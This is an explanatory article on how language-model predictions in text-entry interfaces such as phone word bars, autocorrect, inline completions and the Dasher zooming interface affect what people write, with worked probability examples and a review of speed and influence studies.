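# How language-model predictions in text-entry interfaces shape what people write and choose

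## What does a language model do when someone enters text?

Predictive text entry is a family of methods for entering words into a phone or computer with less effort than typing every letter. Phone keyboards, email programs and word processors all use it. Engineers first built word suggestions for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the methods and devices for people who cannot rely on speech (Li and Feit, 2026, *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*).

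Nearly all of these systems use a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next letter, word or phrase, given the text so far. A predictive interface is any text-entry system that uses those probabilities to determine what appears on the screen or what is easy to enter. Different interfaces can use the same model to show a row of single words, a finished email or a screen full of letter boxes, and the user's task is different in each case.

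### Next-word probability and surprisal

Suppose someone has typed "I'll see you at the". To use invented numbers, a model might give "office" a probability of 1/2, "station" 1/4, "party" 1/8 and "lighthouse" 1/1024, with all other words sharing the rest. The probabilities reflect which words tend to follow similar text in the model's training text, and they contain no direct information about where this writer is going. Someone going to the lighthouse gets the same list as someone going to the office, unless earlier text has indicated the destination.

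The surprisal of an option is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

So "office" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "station" 2 bits, "party" 3 bits and "lighthouse" 10 bits. Halving a word's probability adds one bit. The probabilities of successive words multiply, so their surprisals add. If "tomorrow" has a probability of 1/4 after "office", the two words together have a surprisal of 3 bits. A word with a high surprisal may still be exactly what the writer means.

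The simplest language models get their probabilities by counting words. In *Language Modeling and Predictive Text Entry for AAC*, Vertanen builds a toy model from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The word "the" occurs 14 times in the 119-word passage, so its probability is 14/119, or about 0.12. This model ignores context. After "can you please help", it gives "of" a higher probability than "us" because "of" is more common overall.

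Counting longer sequences makes the predictions much better. Vertanen uses models trained on a much larger body of text, 1.2 billion words from Project Gutenberg, to predict the word after "can you send me the". When the model uses only the last two words, its top candidates are "most", "truth" and "other". When it uses the last three, they are "money", "letter" and "name". "Manuscript" ranks seventh and "email" is not in the top sixteen, probably because Project Gutenberg consists mostly of old books.

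Neural networks have largely replaced tables of counts. They can use much more context, but their output has the same form, and the words they predict still depend on whose writing, real or imitated, they were trained on. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes work on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Starting a small model's training on artificial text that resembled phone conversations, instead of on ordinary web text, raised the accuracy of next-word prediction by 22.8% in relative terms.

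### The main kinds of predictive interface

A suggestion is a word, phrase or reply that the interface offers and the user can accept or ignore. The most familiar kind appears in the word bar, a row of candidates above the keys of a phone keyboard. The row changes with each keystroke. A tap enters the whole word, but the user first has to look away from the keys, read the candidates and move a finger. Li and Feit cite earlier research in which selecting a suggestion took up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. The same research found that people who use the bar check it much more often than they select from it. Fast typists largely ignore it. Others use it to fix a typo, get a capital letter or check a spelling, as well as to complete words.

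Autocorrect works on text that the user has already entered. In an example of Vertanen's, somebody makes fourteen imprecise taps, and the nearest keys spell "have a fod dat". The software compares possible readings of the taps and picks "have a good day". The usual calculation, which *DuSK* (2025) sets out for a touchpad keyboard, combines two probabilities:

P(word | input) ∝ P(input | word) × P(word)

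The first factor on the right is the probability of these taps if the user meant that word. The second is the probability of the word itself, which the language model supplies. A common word can therefore score higher than a rare one even when the taps fit the rare word somewhat better. Software that infers the intended text from an unclear signal this way is called a decoder. "Intended text" here means what the user would have entered if every option had taken the same effort.

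Autocorrect also changes the text unless the user intervenes, whereas a word in the word bar enters the text only if the user selects it. In *DuSK*, the correction replaces the typed word when the user enters a space, and pressing Backspace immediately afterwards restores the original. On iPhones, autocorrect is on by default and briefly underlines the words it has changed, according to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*.

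Reply buttons offer complete messages before the user has typed anything. The input is the conversation so far, and one tap supplies an answer.

An inline completion appears at the cursor, usually in grey, as a continuation of the user's sentence. Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* explains that in Microsoft's programs, Tab accepts the grey text, and Esc or further typing dismisses it. Writers have to glance to one side to read a word bar, but they are probably already looking where an inline completion appears.

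A probability-weighted interface gives each option screen space in proportion to its probability. In Dasher, the main example, the user steers through nested boxes of letters, and likelier letters have bigger boxes. The user picks every letter instead of accepting or refusing suggestions, and the model affects how much work each letter takes.

### What people have on their devices now

Li and Feit call word suggestions a standard feature of mobile keyboards. Xu and Zhang report that Gboard has billions of users and that language models support features including next-word prediction, phrase completion and proofreading. Apple's keyboard offers words and phrases in a suggestion bar, as well as inline predictions that the user can turn on or off.

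*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes inline suggestions as the most common way for AI suggestions to enter writing in email programs and word processors today. This is plausible for longer writing at a computer, but less obviously so if one counts every tap on a phone's word bar. In September 2026, Office Watch reported that Microsoft had stopped switching text predictions on by default in Word and several versions of Outlook. Users can still turn them on, but presumably fewer people will use them if they have to look for the feature in the settings.

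Suggestions have also grown. Early systems typically proposed one to three words, as Bhat and colleagues recount, and designers avoided long suggestions because reading them took time. Short replies and longer phrases came next. The current products go a good deal further:

- In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced Suggested Replies, which draft a response from the conversation in the user's own style. The rollout was free of charge and began in the United States, in English. Google also gives a figure of 3 billion Gmail users, but that is the number of people with access to Gmail in general, and says little about how many use the new replies.
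- WhatsApp's Writing Help used to rephrase what a user had written. By March it could draft a reply from the chat itself, as reported by Singh (2026), in *WhatsApp rolls out multi-account support for iOS, AI-powered reply suggestions, and more*.
- Apple (2026) announced in June that Smart Reply, its version of reply buttons, could draw on the user's writing style. The release notes for the iPhone's new operating system, in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), add a tool that drafts text from scratch "virtually anywhere you type".

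Drafting on request is a related case, in which the user asks for text instead of being shown it mid-sentence. The boundary between the two is becoming less clear, because some suggestions also supply the content of a message. In Google's own example of Suggested Replies, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie. A suggested answer has to include a decision about the cake, whereas completing "choc" as "chocolate" leaves that decision to the user.

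### Wording, content and held view

A prediction may change three things. Suppose, for example, that a town council invites comments on a plan to close a street to cars, and a resident writes one with a predictive interface.

The *wording* changes if a writer enters "beneficial" where she would otherwise have typed "good". The *content* changes if she writes about air quality instead of the bus route, or expresses support where she would otherwise have been lukewarm. The *expressed view* is the opinion stated in the text, and her *held view* is the opinion she reports afterwards, for instance in a questionnaire.

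These can change independently. She may accept a smoother phrase that makes exactly the point she had in mind. She may include an argument because it was on the screen, send the comment, and still think about the street as she did before. She could also reject a sentence and find it persuasive an hour later, in which case her view has changed without leaving a trace in the text.

Longer suggestions can usually change the meaning of a text more, because a whole sentence has more room for a new argument than a single word. But length is only a rough guide, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

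Bhat and colleagues cite earlier studies, some of which found more predictable language and shorter sentences, others changes in sentiment or framing, and others shifts in attitudes after writing. The attitude findings come mostly from inline completion with deliberately biased models, so they do not show that an ordinary word bar, or a display like Dasher's, changes opinions as much.

### Why the acceptance rate is a poor measure of influence

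Acceptance means inserting a suggestion into the text. Software can log it easily, so companies and researchers often report it. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that, according to an internal Google figure, 70% of the business users who tried Help Me Write, a drafting tool, in Google Docs or Gmail accepted its suggestion. This suggests that people found the drafts usable, but it doesn't measure how much they rewrote or what they would have written on their own.

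The percentage of suggested words that a person accepts depends on how they are counted. *I, Robot?* (2025) followed one AAC user, the study's lead author, who wrote with a highly personalised model. Its log combines all the suggestions that the author accepted while composing a message. If the model suggests five words and the author takes two, and then it suggests seven and the author takes six, the log records eight words out of twelve, or about two thirds. This combined figure doesn't show that the author rejected most of the first suggestion. In 114 of 153 cases the author took every suggested word, but those 153 cases leave out suggestions that the author rejected outright. Most often, the author accepted a single word.

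The study interprets the 114 cases as a sign that the model's output matched what the author wanted to say. That may well be true, but the log would look the same if the author had sometimes settled for a phrase that was close enough, which is plausible when typing is slow and tiring.

Counting accepted suggestions can overstate how much they influence what people write. If the resident was going to type "beneficial" anyway and took it from the word bar after three letters, the suggestion didn't change her comment.

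An acceptance count can also understate influence. When someone glances at the word bar without tapping, they may read words that the count doesn't record. It also doesn't record changes in how people write. One participant in Bhat and colleagues' interviews typed quickly on purpose so that the inline assistant would have no pause in which to show ideas. In the same study, the topics in the suggestions predicted the topics in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers accepted directly.

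Counting accepted words doesn't work in a probability-weighted interface, because the interface offers no discrete suggestions to accept. The count also can't capture the view a writer holds, because that view isn't in the text.

### What a comparison group adds

We can't know how much the suggestions influenced the resident's comment, because we can't see what she would have written without them. Having her write it again without suggestions wouldn't show this, because she would no longer be writing it for the first time.

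Even detailed logs do not fill the gap on their own, because a model computes its suggestions from the text so far. A writer who has begun on air quality will see suggestions about air quality. The suggested topics would then match the essay's topics even if the suggestions had no effect. This is a reason for some caution about the correlation between suggested and written topics in *Reactive Writers*, even when accepted text is excluded.

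Researchers get around the problem by estimating an average effect across many people. They randomly assign people to write on the same question with or without suggestions. If the groups are large enough, they will be roughly similar in prior opinions, writing habits and typing skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of the essays written without suggestions mention air quality, compared with 55% of those written with them. The estimated effect is an increase of 15 percentage points. Researchers can compute this without knowing whether anybody pressed Tab to accept a suggestion, but they can't tell from it which writers the suggestions influenced.

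Bhat and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier online experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. After cleaning, the data covered 462 participants who wrote with no AI, 423 who wrote with a model biased in favour of social media and 406 who wrote with a model biased against it. Comparing the AI groups with the no-AI group captures every effect of inline suggestions, including the interruptions, while comparing the two AI groups captures mainly the effect of the direction of the bias, since both had text appearing at the cursor. The cleaning may be a weak point, because it reduced the sample from 1,506 sessions to 1,291, partly by excluding unusually long or short ones. If suggestions affect session length, these exclusions could leave the groups slightly less comparable than random assignment made them.

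Researchers also need the comparison group to separate the effect of the suggestions on people's opinions from the effect of writing. Composing an argument may shift a person's opinion with no model involved, so asking writers what they think before and after the task would mix the two effects. People in the comparison group also write the essay, so researchers can subtract the effect of writing by itself.

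## How does an interface that enlarges likely text work?

Word bars and inline completions supplement ordinary typing, so a user who dislikes them can keep using the keys. Dasher replaces the keys with a moving display that the user steers through. The display contains every possible text, and a language model determines how much space each text gets.

David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, had the idea on a bus to Denver airport in December 1997. As he recounts in *Press Information* (2002), he and Mike Lewicki were wondering how to shrink a pocket computer when the keyboard kept it big. He had a prototype about a week later, and David Ward, a PhD student in his department, turned it into software that people could use.

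MacKay's 2004 article *Dasher* makes two criticisms of keyboards. A choice among 64 keys could convey 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64, but a character of English carries only about 1 bit because so much of the text is predictable. Keys also register only up or down, although a finger can point with great precision.

### A library of every possible book

MacKay explains Dasher with an imaginary library that holds every possible book in alphabetical order on a single shelf. The first book contains only the letter a. Far to its right are the books that begin "all good things must come to an end", followed closely by those that begin "all good things must come to an enema". Writing a text means finding the book that contains it. To write "hello", a person goes to the h section, then to the he section inside it, then to the hel section, and so on.

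Dasher gives each book shelf space in proportion to the probability of its text, because writing this way would be laborious if every letter had equal space. Few texts begin with x, so the x section is narrow. In *Dashing along*, Joyce (2003) points out that an article of pure gibberish is also in the library, but in a very small book on a very small shelf.

The screen shows a column of boxes, one for each letter in alphabetical order, with a box for the space character after z. Each box contains smaller boxes for the letters that could come next. A screenshot in Ward and MacKay's *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction* (2002) shows the h box, in which a, e, i, o, u and y take up most of the room and the words "had" and "have" are already legible.

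The user points at a spot with a mouse, a finger or their gaze, and the display zooms in on it. The pointer's height determines which letter's box grows, and its horizontal position determines how fast. A letter enters the text when its box crosses the middle of the screen (Rough, Vertanen and Kristensson, *An Evaluation of Dasher with a High-Performance Language Model*, 2014). Pointing to the left of the middle zooms back out and removes the most recent letters.

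Ward and MacKay's *Script of Demonstration of Dasher* shows how a user writes the word "introduction". The user steers into the i box, where n is large, and then into n and t. "Interest" and "into" are now visible, but the user wants neither, so they look for the smaller r box. As they get close to it, "introduce" and "introduction" come into view, and a very small movement takes them through the boxes for all the remaining letters.

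Users do not have to aim exactly, because the picture keeps moving and they can correct a slight drift with their next movement, much as a driver does.

### Arithmetic coding in reverse

The layout comes from arithmetic coding, a method of compressing text. MacKay explains it with a ruler whose left half is labelled 0 and right half 1. Halving each half gives quarters labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. With further halving, any small piece of the ruler has a string of binary digits as its address.

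The same ruler can also be divided by letters, with each letter given a length equal to its probability and each letter's piece divided among the letters that might follow. Every text then has its own piece of the ruler too. To compress a text, a program looks for the shortest binary address that falls inside the text's piece. Likely texts have long pieces, so their addresses can be short.

Suppose the alphabet has only three letters, a, b and c, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every position. (In a real model, the probabilities would depend on the context.) On a line from 0 to 1, the letter a takes 0 to 0.6, b takes 0.6 to 0.9 and c takes 0.9 to 1.

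The piece for "a" divides in the same proportions. The first 60%, for "aa", ends at 0.36, and the next 30%, for "ab", runs from 0.36 to 0.54. The width of "ab" is 0.18, which is 0.6 × 0.3, the probability of the whole string. Similarly, "ca" occupies the first 60% of c's piece, from 0.90 to 0.96, and has a width of 0.06. The surprisals are −log₂(0.18) = 2.47 bits for "ab" and −log₂(0.06) = 4.06 bits for "ca".

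| String | Place on the line | Width | Surprisal | Time at 5 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 to 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.47 bits | 0.29 s |
| ab | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.18 | 2.47 bits | 0.49 s |
| ac | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.06 | 4.06 bits | 0.81 s |
| ca | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.06 | 4.06 bits | 0.81 s |
| cc | 0.99 to 1 | 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 1.33 s |

A compression program could store "ab" as 011, the address of the piece from 0.375 to 0.5. For "ca" it would need five digits, 11101. Both codes are slightly longer than the surprisal because a code can't contain a fraction of a digit. This rounding happens only once per text, so it hardly matters in a long one.

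Compression turns a text into a number, and Dasher does the reverse. The number is the spot on the line that the user is heading for, and zooming in specifies it more exactly. Someone who steers steadily towards 0.45 in the example writes "a", then "ab", then "aba", then "abab". Joyce quotes MacKay as saying that he turned the mapping "on its head". MacKay also used the prototype to teach arithmetic coding to his students from January 1998.

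### From bits to seconds

The times in the table follow from the zooming. For "ab" to fill the screen, the display has to enlarge the line by a factor of 1/0.18, or about 5.6. For "ca" the factor is about 16.7. One bit corresponds to one doubling, so if the display zooms at a constant 5 bits a second, it doubles in size five times a second, and

time in seconds = surprisal ÷ 5

The times for "ab" and "ca" differ by only about a third of a second, but such differences add up over longer text. A hundred characters would take 40 seconds at an average of 2 bits each and 80 seconds at an average of 4 bits each.

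Five bits a second is an assumption, and rough arithmetic suggests that it suits a practised mouse user better than somebody writing by gaze. According to Wallach's slides, also titled *Dasher*, the program's model compresses most English to about 2 bits per character. At five characters to a word, an expert who writes 34 words a minute therefore enters about 5.7 bits a second. The gaze users in the second experiment by Rough and colleagues averaged 14.2 words a minute by the end, or about 2.5 bits a second. One of them never set the zoom above 2.65 bits a second, while another raised it beyond 6 and ended up writing more slowly than average. Halving the assumed speed would double every time in the table but not change the ratios.

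The formula also leaves out the time people spend reading, searching and correcting. An unlikely letter may start out too small to see, so it probably takes longer to write than its surprisal alone would suggest. Still, the basic relation held in *DasherVR* (Pape, Ackermann and colleagues, 2023), where 20 people wrote German sentences with a virtual-reality version of the interface. They wrote sentences with a higher average surprisal more slowly (a correlation of −0.81).

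### Where the box sizes come from

MacKay called the original language model "embarrassingly crude" in his 2004 article. It counts how often each letter occurs in a training text, then each pair of letters, each triplet, and so on up to sequences of six. To predict the next letter, it uses the counts for the five characters before it and blends them with counts for shorter contexts. This method, called prediction by partial matching (PPM), is another technique from text compression.

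The blending matters because long contexts are often rare in the training text. Rough and colleagues describe a British English training file of only 55,000 words. If a user has written "lighth" and the sequence "ighth" never occurs in the file, the model can still use what follows "ghth", "hth" or just "h".

PPM has no dictionary or grammar, but the display often behaves as if it had both, because letter sequences alone capture much of what is predictable in English. The lack of a dictionary makes it easy to switch languages by loading a different training file. By 2004 Dasher worked in eighteen languages besides English.

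The model also adapts as the user writes. Each character raises the corresponding count, and the program can save the user's text and train on it the next time it starts. The demonstration script uses "kournikova" as an example of a string that takes a while to write. A new word becomes easier to write after a single use, according to *The longer explanation* by Ace Centre, the British charity that now looks after the software.

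Rough and colleagues measured how much adaptation helps by running 1,347 sentences from real phone emails through different models. They report perplexity, which is the number of equally likely letters that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one. PPM scored 5.6 without adaptation and 4.6 with it. That is a drop from about 2.5 to 2.2 bits per character, so at a constant zoom speed the same text would take roughly 11% less time. A fixed model, trained on 3.1 billion characters of tweets and then reduced in size, scored 4.2 over the whole set. But after about 900 sentences, the small adaptive model did about as well.

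Pape and colleagues explain that Dasher's developers altered PPM so that it never gives a character a probability of zero, which means users can write any text. A character's box may be too small to appear on the screen, but the boxes are in alphabetical order, so the user knows where to find it. Someone who wants an invisible k can aim between j and l and wait for it to grow.

The time needed to write an unlikely letter also rises slowly compared with the letter's improbability. A letter with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, or 2 seconds at the assumed speed, while one with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits, or 4 seconds.

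Misspellings are slow to write for the same reason. Joyce almost always types "hte" for "the" on a keyboard, but found it hard to do so in Dasher because Dasher gives "t" so little space inside the "h" box. This helps when the misspelling is accidental. But PPM predicts only from counts of letter sequences, so someone who wants to write "hte" on purpose, perhaps to quote a typo, is slowed just as much.

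### Compared with a three-word list

In the earlier example, the probabilities for the word after "I'll see you at the" were 1/2 for "office", 1/4 for "station", 1/8 for "party" and 1/1024 for "lighthouse". We now add "library" at 1/16.

A bar with three slots would show "office", "station" and "party". Each takes one tap, although "office" is four times as likely as "party". "Lighthouse" is not listed, so the user has to type enough letters for it to appear, or the whole word if it never does. "Library" is 64 times as likely as "lighthouse", but it is not listed either, so the user has to start typing it too.

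With the same probabilities, a person writing at 5 bits a second on a Dasher-like display would take 0.2 seconds to write "office", 0.4 for "station", 0.6 for "party", 0.8 for "library" and 2 for "lighthouse". The time would rise gradually as words became less likely, and the help would not suddenly stop at the fourth most likely word.

A person can ignore the word bar and type each word with as many keystrokes as it would take without a language model. Dasher's users can't ignore the model, because it sets the size of every box they steer through. That doesn't by itself show that they choose the easier word more often.

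In *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction*, Ward and MacKay call looking at a list of completions "a gamble", because the word may not be there and the user has to stop spelling to check. The problem is worse with a gaze-controlled keyboard, since the user also needs their eyes to select the keys. Dasher puts the last few letters and the most likely next ones in the same part of the screen, and choosing a predicted word is the same activity as spelling an unpredicted one.

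People using Dasher have to watch the screen constantly. Wallach lists this as its main defect, though she adds that any predictive system has it. A touch typist can look away from the screen while writing.

### Speed with a mouse

Ward, Blackwell and MacKay's 2000 conference paper, *Dasher*, reported speeds of up to 34 words a minute, compared with a typical 40 to 60 for ten-finger typing. Their 2002 journal article, also called *Dasher*, reported about 20 words a minute for beginners after an hour of practice.

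Wallach's slides describe what is probably the same test. Ten volunteers took dictation from Jane Austen's *Emma* in twelve five-minute exercises, with keyboard exercises in between. MacKay's 2004 article reports that typical beginners reach 25 words a minute after an hour, but his *Press Information* gives a range of 15 to 25, so the journal's figure of 20 seems safer. The fastest user he mentions is Ward, at 39 words a minute.

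Dictation from *Emma* gave Dasher an advantage. *Dictation experiments*, a page from MacKay's Inference Group, explains that the group had trained the model on other parts of the same novel. The model had therefore already counted the characters' names and many of Austen's habitual phrases. People writing their own emails with a general training file would presumably be slower, at least until the model had adapted.

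*Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction* reports that all the mouse users made fewer errors with Dasher than with a standard keyboard. But MacKay did not recommend that ten-finger typists switch. He thought Dasher would be most useful where a full keyboard is impractical, as on a pocket computer, or for people who can't use one.

### Speed by gaze

The best-known result comes from the 2002 eye-tracker test. After an hour of practice, Dasher users could write at up to 25 words a minute, while users of an on-screen keyboard with word completion switched on reached only 15 and made about five times as many errors.

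This test was very small. Two experts and two novices used Dasher, and two people who were experts on the ordinary QWERTY layout used the on-screen keyboard. Rough and colleagues note that the Dasher experts were Ward and MacKay, who built the system. One reached 25 words a minute and the other 22, while the novices reached about 12 and 14. The novices were no faster than the best keyboard result, so the advantage in the headline figure comes from the experts' speeds.

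Asked whether a mistake in Dasher might change the meaning of a text, MacKay replied that nobody had formally studied it. He posted two of his own dictation samples. The error counts were five and four, but he could find only two errors in each. These included a missing space and a missing letter in "necessary". He had also left the words "with her" out of a sentence that reads perfectly well without them, which makes the omission harder for a reader to spot than a spelling mistake.

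Rough, Vertanen and Kristensson ran two larger comparisons with students. Participants wrote sentences from real phone emails from memory, using both Dasher and a gaze keyboard, on which they pressed a key by staring at it. Dasher used the model trained on tweets. Nine participants spent 90 minutes with each interface in the first experiment, and twelve spent 135 minutes with each in the second.

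| Experiment and measure | Dasher, first session | Dasher, last session | Keyboard, first session | Keyboard, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: words a minute | 6.6 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 1: character errors | 9.9% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| 2: words a minute | 8.2 | 14.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 2: character errors | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

Dasher ended up about twice as fast in both experiments. The differences in error rate were not statistically significant, so the fivefold gap from 2002 did not reappear.

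The speed result is much better evidence than the 2002 test, but the keyboard was a fairly weak comparison. In the first experiment, participants had to look at a key for a full second to select it, which limited them to 12 words a minute. In the second, they could shorten that time after the fifth session, but this made little difference to their speed. The paper describes a standard gaze keyboard and mentions no word prediction, so part of Dasher's lead may come from having a language model at all, rather than from zooming.

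Participants in other research have averaged 20 words a minute after ten 15-minute sessions on a gaze keyboard that let them adjust how long they had to look at a key to select it. That is faster than the Dasher users in Rough and colleagues' study, but Rough and colleagues warn against comparing speeds across experiments with different people, equipment and texts. The same caution applies to an earlier Finnish study they summarise, in which twelve people reached 17.3 words a minute with Dasher after 150 minutes. That study did not test a keyboard for comparison, and its language model was trained on a novel.

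In both experiments participants preferred Dasher to the keyboard, which several said tired their eyes. Their main criticism of Dasher was how it handled corrections. One found it hard to get back a level after entering a letter, and another could not always see where "back" was. MacKay had admitted in 2002 that correcting errors by gaze felt clumsy. To zoom out, the user has to look away from the text ahead.

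### Later versions

Dasher can work with input devices that give much less control than a mouse. In 2004 MacKay described a version for people who can point in only one dimension, and others in development that use one or two buttons. He also described a version that a user would steer by breathing, with the amount of air in the lungs moving the pointer up and down.

Speech Dasher (Vertanen and MacKay, 2010) combines zooming with speech recognition. The user says a sentence and then steers through the recogniser's possible readings of it. In a test, three users, one of them MacKay, averaged 40 words a minute, compared with 20 in ordinary Dasher. The recogniser got 22% of the words wrong, but only 1.8% were wrong after correction, compared with 1.3% in ordinary Dasher. The benefit depended on the recogniser's accuracy. It got nearly half of a German speaker's words wrong, and that user wrote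 at only 23 words a minute.

Speech Dasher also doesn't keep box sizes strictly proportional to probability. In early prototypes, too many small boxes made steering difficult, so Vertanen and MacKay removed options with a probability below 0.2 from the main display. To write anything else, the user steers into a red "escape" box and finds or spells the word there. Users can still write any word, but the less likely ones take an extra step, a little like words left off a suggestion list.

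The virtual-reality version kept the original letter model and projected the boxes onto a whiteboard in a simulated seminar room. Pape and colleagues measured an average writing speed of 9.4 words a minute over 15 to 20 minutes, rising to about 12.6 in the last five sentences. Uncorrected errors averaged 0.92%. Two of the 20 participants felt rather nauseous afterwards. Nausea may be a particular risk when letters move quickly towards someone wearing a headset.

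Ace Centre's *About Dasher* describes version 5 as the current release and version 6 as an early prototype that runs in a web browser. Planned changes include a new prediction model, a simpler interface and a tutorial.

No version of Dasher built on a large language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although a small project could easily have escaped notice. Speed may be one obstacle, because Dasher needs probabilities for many boxes at once while the picture is moving. In 2002 MacKay was already weighing the time spent computing predictions against the time spent redrawing the screen. Most large models also predict chunks of several letters, which the software would have to convert into single-letter boxes.

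The nearest recent work is *LLM Powered Text Entry Decoding and Flexible Typing on Smartphones*, in which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model called FLAN-T5 as a decoder for phone keyboards whose keys stay the same size. The decoder's first guess was right for 93.1% of the words that people drew as gestures across the keys and 95.4% of those that they tapped.

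## When does making an option easier change the choice?

Dasher's users can write any text, but text that its language model predicts is unlikely takes longer to enter. This changes what they write only if some of them give up a wording to save time. A language model can also affect text without slowing anyone down. Software may interpret an unclear tap as part of a more common word, or a writer may notice a word on the screen before she has chosen her own. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how each of these effects could happen, but not how often they do.

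### Effort

Take the resident who is commenting on the plan to close a street to cars. She has written "The plan is" and would like to add "tolerable". The model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "tolerable" a probability of 0.01, so the odds are 10 to 1. The gap in surprisal is

log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.01) = log₂(10) = 3.32 bits

On a probability-weighted interface, "tolerable" therefore takes 0.66 seconds longer than "good" at 5 bits a second, and 6.6 seconds longer at 0.5 bits a second. If she cares only about meaning and effort, she will write "good" whenever

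value of "tolerable" − value of "good" < cost of the extra effort

Both sides need the same unit, and seconds are the simplest. Suppose she would spend up to three extra seconds to write "tolerable" instead of "good". She then writes "tolerable" at the faster speed and "good" at the slower one, even though her opinion of the plan hasn't changed.

| Odds in favour of the likelier option | Gap in surprisal | Extra time at 5 bits a second | Extra time at 2.5 bits a second | Extra time at 0.5 bits a second |
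|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 bit | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 2 s |
| 10 to 1 | 3.32 bits | 0.66 s | 1.33 s | 6.6 s |
| 100 to 1 | 6.64 bits | 1.33 s | 2.66 s | 13.3 s |
| 1,000 to 1 | 9.97 bits | 1.99 s | 3.99 s | 19.9 s |

For ordinary English text, these speeds are about 30, 15 and 3 words a minute. The practised gaze users in the last section wrote at close to the middle speed.

Slow input exposes more people to this effect. Suppose 100 residents all prefer "tolerable", and the most time each would spend on it is spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds. About 7 of them write "good" at 5 bits a second, and about 66 do at 0.5 bits a second. This assumes that slow writers put the same value on a word, in seconds, as fast writers, which may not be true. Somebody who can write only a few sentences an hour might choose each word with more care, or might be too tired to.

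An ordinary keyboard already favours short words. "Tolerable" and a space take ten keystrokes, while "good" and a space take five. If the word bar shows "good", and selecting it takes the time of three keystrokes, the upper figure that Li and Feit cite, the gap grows from five keystrokes to seven. Most of that gap was there before the bar appeared. In Dasher, a short word can take longer to write than a long one if the model gives it a lower probability, because the number of letters doesn't matter in itself.

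In rational speech act theory, which comes from research on conversation, speakers weigh what an expression would achieve against the effort of producing it. Arnold (2020) applies the theory to text entry in *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*. Suggestions save more taps on some expressions than on others, so people may come to favour those that have become easier to enter.

Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people wrote image captions on a touchscreen keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when the model's confidence was high. The captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions, 13.9 with constant suggestions and 13.4 with only high-confidence suggestions. If people had just been trying to save taps, they should have written their shortest captions without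 suggestions, when they had to type every letter.

The paper conjectures that suggestions sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone about to write "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" in the suggestion bar, tap it and leave out "green". Typing "green" takes the same few taps whether or not "tennis" is suggested, so saving effort doesn't explain why the suggestion made a difference. The suggestion may have drawn the writer's attention to the noun before they got to the adjective.

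### Inference by a decoder

A decoder can change a text even when the writer has decided what to write and is willing to make the effort to type it. Phone keyboards need decoders because the keys are small compared with a finger. *PhraseFlow* (Zhang and Zhai, 2021) cites earlier research showing that fast typing without autocorrect can get up to 38% of words wrong. Vertanen reports a simulation of imprecise typing, using the emails of 45 employees of the energy company Enron, in which 38.4% of words were wrong without a language model and 5.7% with one. The two figures for unaided typing are so close that they may come from the same research.

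As the first section explained, a decoder multiplies the probability of a word by the probability of the taps if the user meant that word. Suppose a common word has a prior probability (its probability before the software considers the taps) of 0.9 and a rarer word has 0.1. The user means the rarer word, and her taps fit it four times as well. Its probability is then

(0.1 × 4) ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.4 ÷ 1.3 = 0.31

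The decoder enters the common word even though the taps fit the rarer word better. It would enter the rarer word only if the taps fit it more than nine times as well.

This rule makes sense if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose that in 1,000 cases people mean the common word 900 times and the rarer word 100 times, and that their taps point to the right word 80% of the time. The taps then point to the rarer word 260 times, 80 when people meant it and 180 when they didn't. Software that went by the taps alone would make 200 mistakes. The decoder always enters the common word and makes only 100, but all of them happen when someone meant the rarer word.

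Vertanen's toy model gives a more lopsided case. In the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "of" occurs twelve times and "or" once, so the taps would have to fit "or" more than twelve times as well as "of" for the keyboard to choose it. A model that takes account of context can do better, for example by raising the probability of "or" after "either". This helps with rare words in ordinary places, but not when a writer wants to say something unusual for the context, because the better model will assign a higher probability to other words.

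In all of these cases, the writer's text changes without any change in her preference. If she notices the wrong word, she has to decide whether correcting it is worth the effort. She can also easily miss a substitution that makes sense, such as "of" for "or" in a loosely written sentence.

Dasher uses the same kind of probabilities without guessing what the user meant. If two options have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer one has a surprisal log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits higher, and the taps have to favour it by the same amount before a decoder will pick it. A Dasher user supplies those extra bits by steering for longer. She can see that the letter hasn't been entered yet, and the display keeps zooming until she reaches it. A phone keyboard has to choose a word from whatever information the taps gave, often as soon as the user presses the space bar.

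In Vertanen's demonstration, a user who wants to write "Theta" has already written "The". The boxes for the next letters, t to x, are all about the same size, because the training text lacks words such as "Theta" and "Theurgist". This makes "Theta" slow to write, but the user can still steer to the t, and the model doesn't change the word to "There".

Steering errors may also favour likely text, because a shaky pointer or an imprecise eye tracker is more likely to drift into a large box than a small one. But the user can see the wrong letter as it enters the text and zoom back out.

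### Attention and defaults

Arnold cites research in which writers planned their sentences only a few words ahead. A suggestion can therefore appear before the writer has chosen the next phrase.

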